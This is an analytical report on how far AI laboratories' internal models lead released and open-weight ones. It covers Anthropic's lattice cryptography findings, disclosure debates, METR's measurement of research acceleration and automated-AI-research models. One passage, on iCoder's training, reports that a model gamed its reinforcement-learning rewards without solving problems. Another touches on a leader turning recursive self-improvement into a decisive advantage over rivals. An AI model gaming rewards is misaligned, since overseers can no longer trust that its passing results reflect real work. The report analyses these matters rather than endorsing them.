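A laboratory may have a model that is stronger than the released ones and that no customer can use in any form, as with GPT-6.1 Astra in September. The gap closes when that laboratory or a competitor releases a model as good.

A laboratory may also have released the model, but with safeguards that block some uses. According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Reportedly Broke Into NSA Classified Systems During Test*, Anthropic's launch post describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as the same underlying model. Anthropic lifted some cybersecurity safeguards in the Mythos version for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. VPNCentral is a minor outlet, but OpenAI has a similar arrangement, in which the public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cyber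 requests. This sort of gap hardly affects a novelist or an accountant, but for someone probing a bank's network it may last until the safeguards are removed or somebody publishes weights of equal ability. A downloaded model that only matches Fable 5 on benchmarks could therefore do things that Fable 5 refuses to do.

A laboratory may also run a released model with far more computation than any customer would pay for. It can run thousands of copies on one problem for weeks, compare their answers and keep the best. An outsider with enough money could in principle do the same, so this advantage comes from a larger budget and shrinks as computation gets cheaper.

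An impressive result from inside a laboratory often doesn't reveal which of these was responsible. The best-documented example is from November 2026.

### The lattice results

Most encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. A large quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could solve the problem behind RSA, one of the most common methods. The US standards body NIST has therefore approved replacements that run on ordinary computers but should resist quantum ones. Two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Both use "structured" lattices, whose repeating algebraic pattern makes the schemes more efficient but might also make them easier to attack.

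On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography. It said in a statement, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), that unreleased Claude models had found the results. The main result is a quantum algorithm with a quasi-polynomial running time, which grows like n raised to a power of log n, where n measures the size of the problem. For large n, this is much slower than the exponential growth cryptographers had counted on. Aaronson wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that if the result is correct, two of the basic problems behind lattice cryptography no longer count as hard for a quantum computer.

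It still breaks nothing. An algorithm that is faster on very large problems can be much slower on problems of realistic size. Suppose an old method takes 2^(n/4) steps and a new one takes 2^((log₂ n)³). These formulas are invented, but they have the right general form.

| n | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^64 steps | 2^512 steps |
| 16,384 | 2^4096 steps | 2^2744 steps |

The new method outperforms existing ones only in the second row, and real systems match the first. IT-Administrator reports that even 2^1000 quantum operations would not come close to breaking the smallest versions of the two standards. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) gives the figure as 2^1000 quantum bits, and notes that such a machine would need more atoms than the observable universe contains. The usual way to strengthen the standards is to add more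 blocks of fixed size. This keeps n at 256, so it does not move them towards the region where the new method is better.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), an independent panel of 21 cryptographers, had examined the drafts. According to its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already far from practical. Anthropic reported no better attack for ordinary computers, and its other papers strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. But CIRG thinks it is reasonable to expect improvements to the attack soon, and it advised NIST to standardise more alternatives.

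The case is strong evidence that an unreleased model produced something that surprised specialists. Nadim Kobeissi, an applied cryptographer who read the papers early, said the result "seems to have been entirely discovered by prompting Claude", according to ETV Bharat. But Steven Galbraith, a mathematician at the University of Auckland quoted in Ilanko's (2026) *AI company finds weakness in future cybersecurity*, pointed out that Anthropic had not disclosed how long the project took or what the computing cost. In July, Anthropic disclosed more about two smaller results from Claude Mythos Preview. It says one of them, an attack on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK, took one researcher working with the model a week. Without comparable details for the November result, and without a test that gives a released Claude model the same problem and budget, outsiders cannot tell how much of the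 achievement came from a better model and how much from more computation.

The episode also shows that a hidden advance may not give its holders a usable advantage. For two weeks, Anthropic, a group of cryptographers and the US government knew something important about lattices that almost nobody else did, but none of them could have used it to decrypt a message.

### Was the secrecy warranted?

Anthropic gave its results to several members of the review group on 16 November, and other researchers heard of them after a mid-month workshop at MIT. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, traces how the rumours then grew. On 26 November *Nature* ran a story about a possibly devastating breakthrough. Three days later the review group put up a new website, where it promised a statement but didn't give the subject. According to Wheatley (2026),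 in *Cryptography researchers form new group amid rising speculation*, an Anthropic engineer, Steve Weis, shared the link and then had to explain that the group was independent and that he hadn't meant to hint at anything. By then people were speculating about RSA and the signatures that protect cryptocurrencies, though the papers affect neither.

Even the paper's title leaked. Charles Hoskinson, one of the cryptographers Anthropic had briefed, posted a cryptographic hash of it, a kind of fingerprint that hid the title but would let him prove later that he had known it. Aaronson recounts that Michael DeBono used Gemini and Fable to guess plausible titles until one matched the hash.

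Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne thought Anthropic had waited too long to disclose the result. He said "there was little reason to keep it secret for so long" because it had no immediate consequences for online security, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws*. Kobeissi asked why the company had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left it to "random folks like me" to reassure the public, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). Knodel puts more of the blame on the commentators, who could have waited for an orderly disclosure. CIRG welcomed such research when laboratories disclose it responsibly.

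Two weeks does not seem long for outsiders to check a 283-page paper on a subject where a mistake could cause panic. Murray's argument also depends on knowing that the attack was harmless, and Anthropic and its reviewers needed time to establish that. The critics have a stronger case about communication. Hours before publication, Kobeissi said publicly that the result did not affect Bitcoin or Ethereum, without revealing anything about the method. Anthropic could have made a similar statement as soon as the rumours reached the press.

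Two days after the papers, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US federal bodies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but said these posed no immediate and widespread threat. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) notes that they did not name the systems. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, could not establish whether the warning referred to the lattice papers. The NSA spoke of several companies and left its guidance on the lattice standards unchanged, which suggests it may have meant something else. The same day, eight companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google endorsed a faster move to the new standards in OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*.

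Eamonn Postlethwaite, a cryptographer at King's College London, offered three possible explanations in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*. Somebody may have found a new attack on today's encryption, a quantum attack that needs a smaller machine, or a better way to correct errors in quantum computers. He added that no public evidence favours any of them. If the agencies did mean further results, the laboratories are holding back discoveries as well as models, and a count of release dates would miss those discoveries.

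### Will the gap shrink or grow?

Competition pushes laboratories to release their models. A finished model earns nothing until customers can use it, and OpenAI and Anthropic release models so often that one held back for four months may no longer be better than what others sell. GPT-6 Astra is an example of how strong this pressure can be. OpenAI began rolling it out 27 days after warning that it might be critically dangerous.

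Part of the gap also consists of models that are still unfinished. A laboratory's newest model may excel at mathematics but be slow, expensive and unreliable at ordinary tasks, so its staff may prefer the released model for most work. Such a model gives the laboratory a smaller practical lead than one would expect from its best results.

But several other pressures to widen the gap are growing. A laboratory that finds a serious fault may hold a model back indefinitely, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Filters against misuse also widen the gap for some abilities, even when the model is released on time. A delay in training, however, narrows the gap. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic postponed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, which gives released models time to catch up with what the company already has.

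Chips are also scarce, so a laboratory might have enough hardware to run a very large model for a few thousand employees but not for millions of customers. It can then keep the large model for itself, train a smaller one on its outputs and sell the smaller one.

Distillation gives laboratories another reason to delay a release, because competitors can train their own models on the outputs of any model on sale. In September 2026 the NSA (2026), the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published an advisory accusing Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. A company that believes distillation shortens its lead by months may decide to use a model internally for longer before releasing it, though it would have to weigh that against the lost sales. So far no laboratory has publicly given distillation as its reason for withholding a flagship model.

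These pressures seem likely to make the gap vary by ability. It will probably stay at a few months or less for writing, office work and ordinary programming, where sales are large and the dangers small. It could grow to many months for offensive cyber skills and other dangerous abilities, even if the model is publicly listed for sale.

A laboratory can also benefit from exaggerating its lead, since investors, recruits and governments all want to be close to the leader and cannot check what it has. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* notes that Anthropic had recently listed on the stock market when it announced the lattice results. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* compares the run-up to recent mathematical announcements from OpenAI and Anthropic to a detective film, with vague posts by employees among the clues. This doesn't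 prove that the companies planned the rumours, and Anthropic itself played down the lattice attack in its statement. But laboratories choose which internal successes to announce and have little reason to publicise the problems their internal models failed to solve, so a series of announced breakthroughs will make those models look further ahead than they are on average.

### Adding the internal gap to the open-weight lag

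Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag on 3 December 2026 was 93 days, the time since Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1. Raschka cautions that laboratories may have reached such scores earlier with private models. Suppose Anthropic's staff had been using Fable 5.1 for three months, or 91 days, before its release. Then

full lead = 91 + 93 = 184 days

Someone using Kimi K3.1 Pro in early December would have had a model roughly as capable as the one Anthropic's staff had at the beginning of June. If the internal gap were two months, the full lead would be about five months, and if it were four months, the lead would be about seven.

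The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of the gap in capability. During those 93 days, the best public score rose from 337 to 368. If Anthropic's internal model in December was three months further along at the same pace, it would have scored close to 400. Its lead over Kimi would then have been about 60 points, about twice its lead in public scores.

Both sums assume that the two gaps can be measured on the same progress curve. This requires today's internal model to be released three months later with the same score, and open-weight developers to reach the same levels afterwards. But a model built for mathematics may be a year ahead in proofs and no better at anything else. If a laboratory improves a model substantially between its first internal use and its release, its staff did not have a model that capable at the start, so the sum overstates the lead. A model that is never released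 does not appear on the public curve.

The sum also applies to people who depend on downloads, and less well to a competing laboratory. Moonshot AI's staff had Kimi K3.1 Pro before the public did, just as Anthropic's staff had Fable 5.1. So

lead over a rival laboratory = leader's internal gap + open-weight lag − rival's internal gap

If both companies use their models privately for three months, the two internal gaps cancel out and the lead is back to 93 days. A Chinese laboratory that releases its models as soon as it finishes them would be further behind than one that has a better unreleased model, even if their public releases looked identical. Anthropic may therefore be about six months ahead of a university or a criminal gang, but much less than that ahead of Moonshot AI.

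### What outsiders can find out

Lawmakers have started to require some disclosure of internal use, but mostly to officials. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of those risks, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The law exempts these summaries from public-records requests. Developers must publish a report on a particular model only when they make that model available to others. State officials might therefore have learned something about GPT-6.1 Astra's risks while the model was still internal and the public had to rely on a newspaper for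 information.

The European Union also ties most of its rules to release. Companies that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) agree to give the EU's AI Office a safety report on each of their most powerful models by the time they put it on the European market. The AI Act also requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross a threshold of training compute, so the Commission may hear of a model well before customers do. However, the Act's preamble excludes models used purely for internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights in the Union. A laboratory that uses a model only to speed up its own research could argue that the model falls under this exception.

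Stix and colleagues wrote their 2025 report on internal deployment for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, before either SB 53 or the European code existed. They found almost no governance of internal deployment, and proposed that companies tell selected outsiders, including governments, about the systems they use internally. California's confidential summaries partly meet that proposal. Neither the Californian nor the European reporting rules require companies to tell the public when staff first used a model, which is the missing fact needed to measure the laboratories' lead rather than estimate it as above.

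Members of Congress don't appear to be much better informed. Hours before Anthropic published the lattice papers, two House members asked for a classified briefing with Anthropic, OpenAI and several agencies about whether advanced models could break encryption, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*.

Outside evaluators have supplied more of the useful dates than any law has. METR's test shows that Claude Mythos Preview existed in March, and the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. But these evaluators see only the models a company chooses to show them, usually when it is preparing a release, and they often publish weeks later. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this, according to the news agency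 ANI. Permanent evaluators could see models that the company has no plans to release, though their contracts will determine how much they can publish.

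## Could automated AI research turn a few months' lead into a lasting one?

Automated AI research could make a short lead last if it speeds up further AI research and the speed-up keeps growing. The gap in capabilities between a laboratory and its rivals would then widen, even if the rivals never fell more than four months behind. The best outside evidence suggests that research at Anthropic now moves at about twice its earlier pace, mostly because of AI. But nobody has shown that these gains compound enough to make a short lead last, and rivals can rent or download many of the same tools.

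### The loop

Developers can improve AI by using more computing power or by getting more out of the same amount with better software. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) count nearly everything except hardware as software, including a model's design, its training method, its data and the tools that let it act as an agent. Software improvements don't have to wait for new chips, so a feedback loop in which AI improves software could run much faster than one in which it improves hardware.

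The loop starts when a laboratory trains a model that can do part of its researchers' work, such as writing the code for an experiment. The researchers then finish more experiments in a month and find improvements sooner. The laboratory uses those improvements to train a stronger model, or to run more copies of the existing one on the same budget. The stronger model does more of the research, so the next improvement comes even sooner.

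Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the end point as recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system can design and develop its own successor without human help, and says "we are not there yet". Eth and Davidson study what would happen once AI could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. They argue that the company could soon run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today, and that dramatically better systems might follow within months even without new chips. A company that reached that point four months before anyone else would have such a workforce to itself during that time.

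### When does research speed itself up?

Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. The loop accelerates only if the AI workforce grows fast enough to more than offset this increasing difficulty. In Eth and Davidson's model, it does if each doubling of research input more than doubles software efficiency. This condition is written r > 1, where r is the number of times efficiency doubles when research input doubles once.

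A simplified case shows why the threshold is one. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the laboratory run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling of the total research done so far takes twice as much work as the doubling before it, but by then the workforce has grown by a factor of 2^r. So

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2 / 2^r

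| r | Change in time from one doubling to the next | If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 13.8 and 15.8 months |
| 1 | None | 12 and 12 months |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 10.4 and 9.1 months |
| 2 | Half as long | 6 and 3 months |

This version counts only the number of AI researchers. If newer ones are also better at research, acceleration is more likely.

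To estimate r, Eth and Davidson compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. For example, OpenAI found that the computing power needed to run the best image recognition systems at a constant level of performance fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. Two hypothetical growth rates for research effort show how r is calculated. If effort had doubled every 20 months over the same period, r would be 20/15, or 1.33. If it had doubled every ten months, r would be 10/15, or 0.67, and the loop would slow down. After looking at several areas of machine learning and computer science, Eth and Davidson conclude that efficiency has probably grown faster than effort, so r is probably above one.

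The estimate is fragile because Eth and Davidson measure research effort by the number of human researchers, who also had more and more computing power for their experiments. If the extra computing power produced part of the improvement, r is lower than estimated, and automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would achieve less than the historical record implies. A follow-up paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, models the process in more detail but draws heavily on the same estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), so it is not an independent check.

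### Two laboratories four months apart

Suppose two laboratories are identical except that one does everything four months after the other. The follower could be a rival company, or it could be everyone who relies on downloaded models, if the leader publishes each model's weights four months after finishing it.

If research progress grows exponentially and doubles every d months, the leader is always ahead by the same factor:

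ratio = 2^(4/d)

With a four-month lead, the ratio of leader to follower is 1.26 if the doubling time is 12 months and 2 if it is four months. In both cases, the follower stays behind by the same ratio over time.

Accelerating growth behaves differently. Let A be a laboratory's accumulated research, starting at 1, and let

A(t) = 1 / (1 − t/24)

with t in months. This is the r = 2 case from the table. A doubles by month 12, again by month 18 and again by month 21. The formula gives infinity at month 24, so it must stop describing anything real before then. Dividing the leader's A by the follower's gives

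ratio = 1 + 4 / (24 − t)

so the ratio depends on how the lag compares with the time left before the formula breaks down. The next table compares this case with steady growth and with much weaker acceleration. In all three the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Month | Steady growth (r = 1) | Weak acceleration (r = 1.2) | Strong acceleration (r = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.26 | 1.27 | 1.33 |
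| 20 | 1.26 | 1.31 | 2 |
| 23 | 1.26 | 1.32 | 5 |

Publishing weights after a fixed delay therefore limits the lead in months, but not the ratio while growth accelerates. To hold the ratio at 1.33 in the strong case, the leader would have to shorten the delay from four months in month 12 to one month in month 21. A longer lag makes the ratio larger throughout. Amodei wrote on 30 November 2026 that the gap between American laboratories rarely exceeds a few months and that their lead over Chinese models rarely exceeds six to 12 months, according to an Associated Press report on WPXI. For a follower nine months behind, the ratio would be 1.75 in month 12 and 3.25 in month 20.

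The strong case is extreme, though. With r = 1.2, the ratio hardly changes in two years, and anyone measuring it would struggle to tell acceleration from steady growth. Eth and Davidson conclude that r is probably above one, but whether a four-month lead would soon become large depends on how far above one r is.

Whether the lead lasts also depends on how much improvement is left to find. Suppose software reaches its limits when A is 12. In the strong case the leader gets there in month 22, when the follower's A is 4, so the ratio peaks at 3. The leader then stops improving, the ratio falls to 2 by month 24, and the follower catches up in month 26. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* treats the distance to the limits of software as one of the main unknowns. If the limits are close, the leader has a few months of large superiority and then loses it, unless it uses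 those months to stop the follower from catching up. Whether it could do so depends on whether it has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overcome all rivals.

### How much faster is research at Anthropic?

METR has conducted the most detailed outside study of how much AI speeds up a leading laboratory. It worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and published its report on 5 November. thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the report at length. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with staff.

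METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

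The speed-up shows mainly in models that outsiders cannot test. Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.7 in its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, and Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes new, unreleased models. According to thezvi, someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept the same pace.

The estimated speed-up also depends on its assumed starting point. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a blog post about Mythos Preview, gives two of Anthropic's earlier estimates. If the change came with Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a factor of 1.86. If it came with Claude Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 points a year to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. The larger factor depends on a jump of about eight points in the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. METR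 used more models and got a result close to the lower figure, so the higher one looks like an accident of timing.

Even if research has sped up, AI need not be the cause. Before METR's report, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* listed other explanations for the jump at Mythos Preview. The jump was a single data point, and Anthropic had been behind on the index and may simply have caught up. Or it may have used an unusually large amount of training compute, since Mythos cost about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times as large. Todd didn't think AI had made Anthropic's researchers three times as fast.

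METR's data are evidence against some of these explanations. Several newer models have followed the jump, and METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. It thinks most of the present acceleration probably comes from AI's help with research. Infobae reports METR's estimate as about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty. But METR also believes other causes played a large part in late 2025.

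A change in training methods could be one cause of the recent acceleration in AI capabilities. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that three of four measures of capability sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth, which tests models on unusual programming problems with only five attempts and no outside tools, did not. Developers have recently trained their models heavily on other kinds of tasks, so some of the acceleration may be specific to tasks that resemble the training. METR acknowledges that its index consists of easily checked tasks and could exaggerate the improvement. It adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison.

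Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic could redact anything in METR's report of about 100 pages, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that METR's own staff disagreed on some points, and that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. A report of doubled progress could help that sale. But METR takes no payment for such work, and its team had not expected to find much acceleration. Thezvi writes that the well-known forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Evidence that changes the minds of people who expected otherwise deserves some weight, even if most of it is secret.

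### Other measures of AI's help

Measures of individual researchers' output show larger gains than METR's estimate of overall progress. Anthropic reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that this implies each researcher's total output has more than doubled, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. That is a big assumption, because models easily produce long-winded code. Others at METR disagree with Kwa, and he notes that only Claude checked his mathematics.

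Self-reports are weaker evidence. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff with access to the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A few months earlier, their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 was about six times. METR considers these answers very weak evidence because staff gave them little thought. In a survey of 349 technical workers listed in METR's *Featured Research*, the median worker reported that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, and METR doubts even this lower estimate.

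Anthropic has also tried to measure how much research Claude does with little help. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Benjamin Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude could be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and doing nearly all of it by the end of the year, according to thezvi. That forecast extends six months of data a long way. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and the rising share may consist mostly of easy jobs. METR's interviewees said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and makes few contributions entirely on its own.

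METR's review covers only Anthropic, and results elsewhere may differ. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's scores on real research tasks as flat. Flat scores suggest that AI is improving more slowly than general benchmarks imply at the research work it would need to do to run the loop without people. Research could still speed up, since people can use AI for coding and make the important decisions themselves.

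### Does METR contradict Anthropic?

Anthropic's own finding is that AI has not caused a sustained doubling of its progress. METR's "about twice as fast" sounds like a contradiction, but METR's figure includes every cause. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI's contribution is

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

so AI by itself would have raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7. "Sustained" matters too. METR thinks that AI's share of the acceleration has grown and that other causes were important at first, so any large effect of AI is at most several months old.

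The two findings can therefore both be true only near METR's central estimate. If progress is 2.8 times as fast, the top of METR's interval, the same calculation gives a factor of 2.4 for AI alone.

There is still disagreement over what the numbers mean for Anthropic's safety rules. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report alongside those rules and concluded that Anthropic seems to have already crossed their threshold of "dramatic acceleration". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded that he agrees with many of METR's conclusions but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up research. He promised that the company would publish its own analysis, including where it stands against the rules, in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

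### What a faster pace does to a lead

When Anthropic's pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 index points a year, a four-month lead grew from about five points to nearly ten. In the earlier formula, if the doubling time falls from 12 months to six, the ratio of the leader to a follower four months behind rises from 1.26 to 1.59.

But after a single change in speed, the ratio stays at 1.59. It keeps growing only if each gain in speed produces another. A year of faster progress at one company is about equally consistent with a one-time gain and the start of continuing acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper METR announced in July 2026, examines both how AI may accelerate research and whether the feedback could sustain itself. METR saw no evidence that limits on ideas, data or computing power would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in this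 because its view of the possible limits changed several times as it learned more.

The lag is a partial test of whether automated research is making the lead last. If a leader doubles its pace while a follower four months behind keeps its old pace, then after a year the follower will be at a level the leader passed eight months earlier. The best open-weight models have not fallen behind like this. In early December 2026, more than a year after Anthropic's acceleration began, the lag on Raschka's index was 93 days.

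There are two likely explanations. Followers may have sped up as well, using AI tools, distillation and published ideas, in which case automated research has not yet favoured the leader much. Or the leader's extra progress may not have been released yet. METR's estimate relies partly on three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express. If models like these are released in 2027 and the lag then jumps, the second explanation will look more likely. But American restrictions on chips and distillation should also lengthen the Chinese lag that year, so it will be hard to tell the causes apart.

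### Experiments need computing power

An AI researcher can propose thousands of experiments in a day, but somebody has to run them on chips. Eth and Davidson treat this as one of two major obstacles to a runaway loop. The limit may explain why people who feel 12 times as productive work at a company that has only doubled its pace. If AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half, such as waiting for experiments, unchanged, the whole speeds up by

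1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) = 1.85

As a made-up example, suppose AI research time is split evenly between writing code and running experiments. Even an AI that wrote code instantly could then at most double the overall speed of research, unless it also made experiments faster.

Eth and Davidson reply that it could, because better algorithms have historically reduced the computing power needed for a given experiment, so the same chips can run more experiments over time. They argue that such efficiency gains could also help with a second obstacle, the months it can take to train each new generation of model. If training takes at least three months, a four-month lead is worth little more than one generation, however clever the researchers are. Laboratories could shorten training runs as efficiency improves, but part of every gain would then go into saving time rather than making the model better. Some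 people have also proposed a compulsory waiting period before a model may help build its successor, which would lengthen the time between generations.

Eth and Davidson make a reasonable case that a shortage of computing power need not stop the feedback loop in automated AI research. The shortage still seems likely to slow the loop, because working around it uses gains in experimental efficiency that researchers could have used for something else. METR studied these limits at Anthropic, but the company redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't check it.

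Limits on computing power hurt followers more than leaders. Mertens and colleagues found that growth in computing power contributed most to progress at the frontier, and followers such as Moonshot AI appear to have far less computing power. A follower that downloads a model as good at research as the leader's can therefore run fewer copies of it and test fewer of its ideas than the leader can. If experiments are the bottleneck, the leader accelerates less, but public weights also do less to help followers catch up.

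### Ideas leak

Leads have been short so far because laboratories learn from one another. If a leader's AI discovers a better training method, rivals may hear of it from a paper, a former employee or the behaviour of the finished model. Anthropic takes the risk of such leaks seriously. McCandlish explained the redactions in METR's report partly by saying that details of what drives the speed-up could be "a roadmap for others to go faster", which implies that other laboratories could use the methods too.

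Leaks keep the lag in months from growing, but if research accelerates, the ratio still grows. A rival who learns of every idea four months late is in the same position as the follower in the calculation above. The ratio would stay constant only if ideas leaked faster and faster as research accelerated.

Improvements found by automated research may well leak more slowly. DeepSeek could learn from o1-preview because OpenAI had released it. When a laboratory uses an improvement only in an internal model, rivals have no product to study. If AI does more of the research, a laboratory could also share each method with fewer employees. But METR found that people still do much of the work at Anthropic, so for now many people know the methods and might change jobs.

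### Followers can use the same tools

If a leader has AI researchers, a follower's best response is to get its own. How well that works depends partly on how good open-weight models are at research. *AUTOLAB* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 36 research and engineering tasks. In each, a model has between two and 12 hours to improve a program or training set-up that works but performs poorly. It can edit the code, run experiments, measure the result and try again. Seven of the tasks involve developing AI models, such as by choosing training data or studying how performance changes with scale. Others involve making programs run faster on ordinary processors or graphics chips.

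For performance tasks, a model scores 0 if it makes no improvement and 0.5 if it matches a human-written solution. The scale is logarithmic, so if the starting program takes 100 seconds and the human's takes ten, a model needs to reach one second for the full score of 1. For other tasks, matching the human solution earns a 1. Xu and colleagues ran each model three times on every task with the same agent software. The table gives the average scores for the main models.

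| Model | Access | All 36 tasks | Seven model-development tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open-weight | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | Open-weight | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| GLM-5 | Open-weight | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Open-weight | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Grok 4.20 | Closed | 0.35 | 0.13 |

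Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored far higher than any other model. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, came out later and still scored about a third lower. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came second, only slightly above the best open-weight models, and the closed models from OpenAI and xAI scored below four open-weight ones. On the tasks closest to AI research, three open-weight models in the table beat every closed model except Opus 4.6.

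Opus led because it kept measuring, editing and trying again, which affected a model's final score more than the quality of its first attempt. GPT-5.4 and others often stopped after a little exploration, or used up all their time without producing a valid solution. Better agent software or training might fix such habits fairly quickly, so this gap may close sooner than a gap in raw ability would. Followers can also make up some of the difference by running a model several times and keeping the best result. When Xu and colleagues counted only each model's best of three runs, Kimi K2.6 reached 0.60, not far below Opus's average of 0.68.

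These results are a rough guide at best. They cover only seven tasks, the models tested now have successors, and every task comes with a clear target and a score. Researchers at a laboratory also have to decide which problems are worth working on, which AutoLab doesn't test.

However, followers can also rent closed models for their research. In *Recursive AI-Led Development of Frontier Industrial Coding Model*, Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in charge of further training Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.6-27B. The team, from the Chinese company DP Technology and universities in Shanghai and Singapore, produced iCoder-27B, a model for designing circuits and writing GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on graphics chips.

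The researchers wrote down their working methods in advance as instructions and reusable code. They also supplied the starting problems and the automatic checks for correct answers, and limited what the agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, could do. GPT-5.6 Sol then built a larger set of problems and trained Qwen on correct worked solutions. Next, it trained Qwen to solve some problems without hints that Qwen had previously solved only with them. Finally, it used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its answers pass the checks. One training objective collapsed, and Qwen found ways to earn rewards without solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol diagnosed these failures and changed the method.

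In the team's own tests, iCoder was a large improvement on the original Qwen. It scored 68.0 on RTLLM, a test of circuit design, compared with 49.6 for the original Qwen, 66.0 for GPT-5.5 and 64.7 for Claude Opus 4.8. On the harder of two sets of GPU-kernel problems, the share of correct answers rose from 28% to 74%. The team published the model.

This is good evidence that a follower can use a leader's product to do skilled research work, and GPU kernels are useful for training AI. But it is much weaker evidence of a loop in which each model trains the next. GPT-5.6 Sol improved a far smaller model in two narrow fields where a computer can check every answer. Alibaba had already done the expensive first stage of training, and iCoder could not take over GPT-5.6 Sol's job and train the next model. Yang and colleagues do not claim a closed loop, and no one outside the team appears to have confirmed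 the scores.

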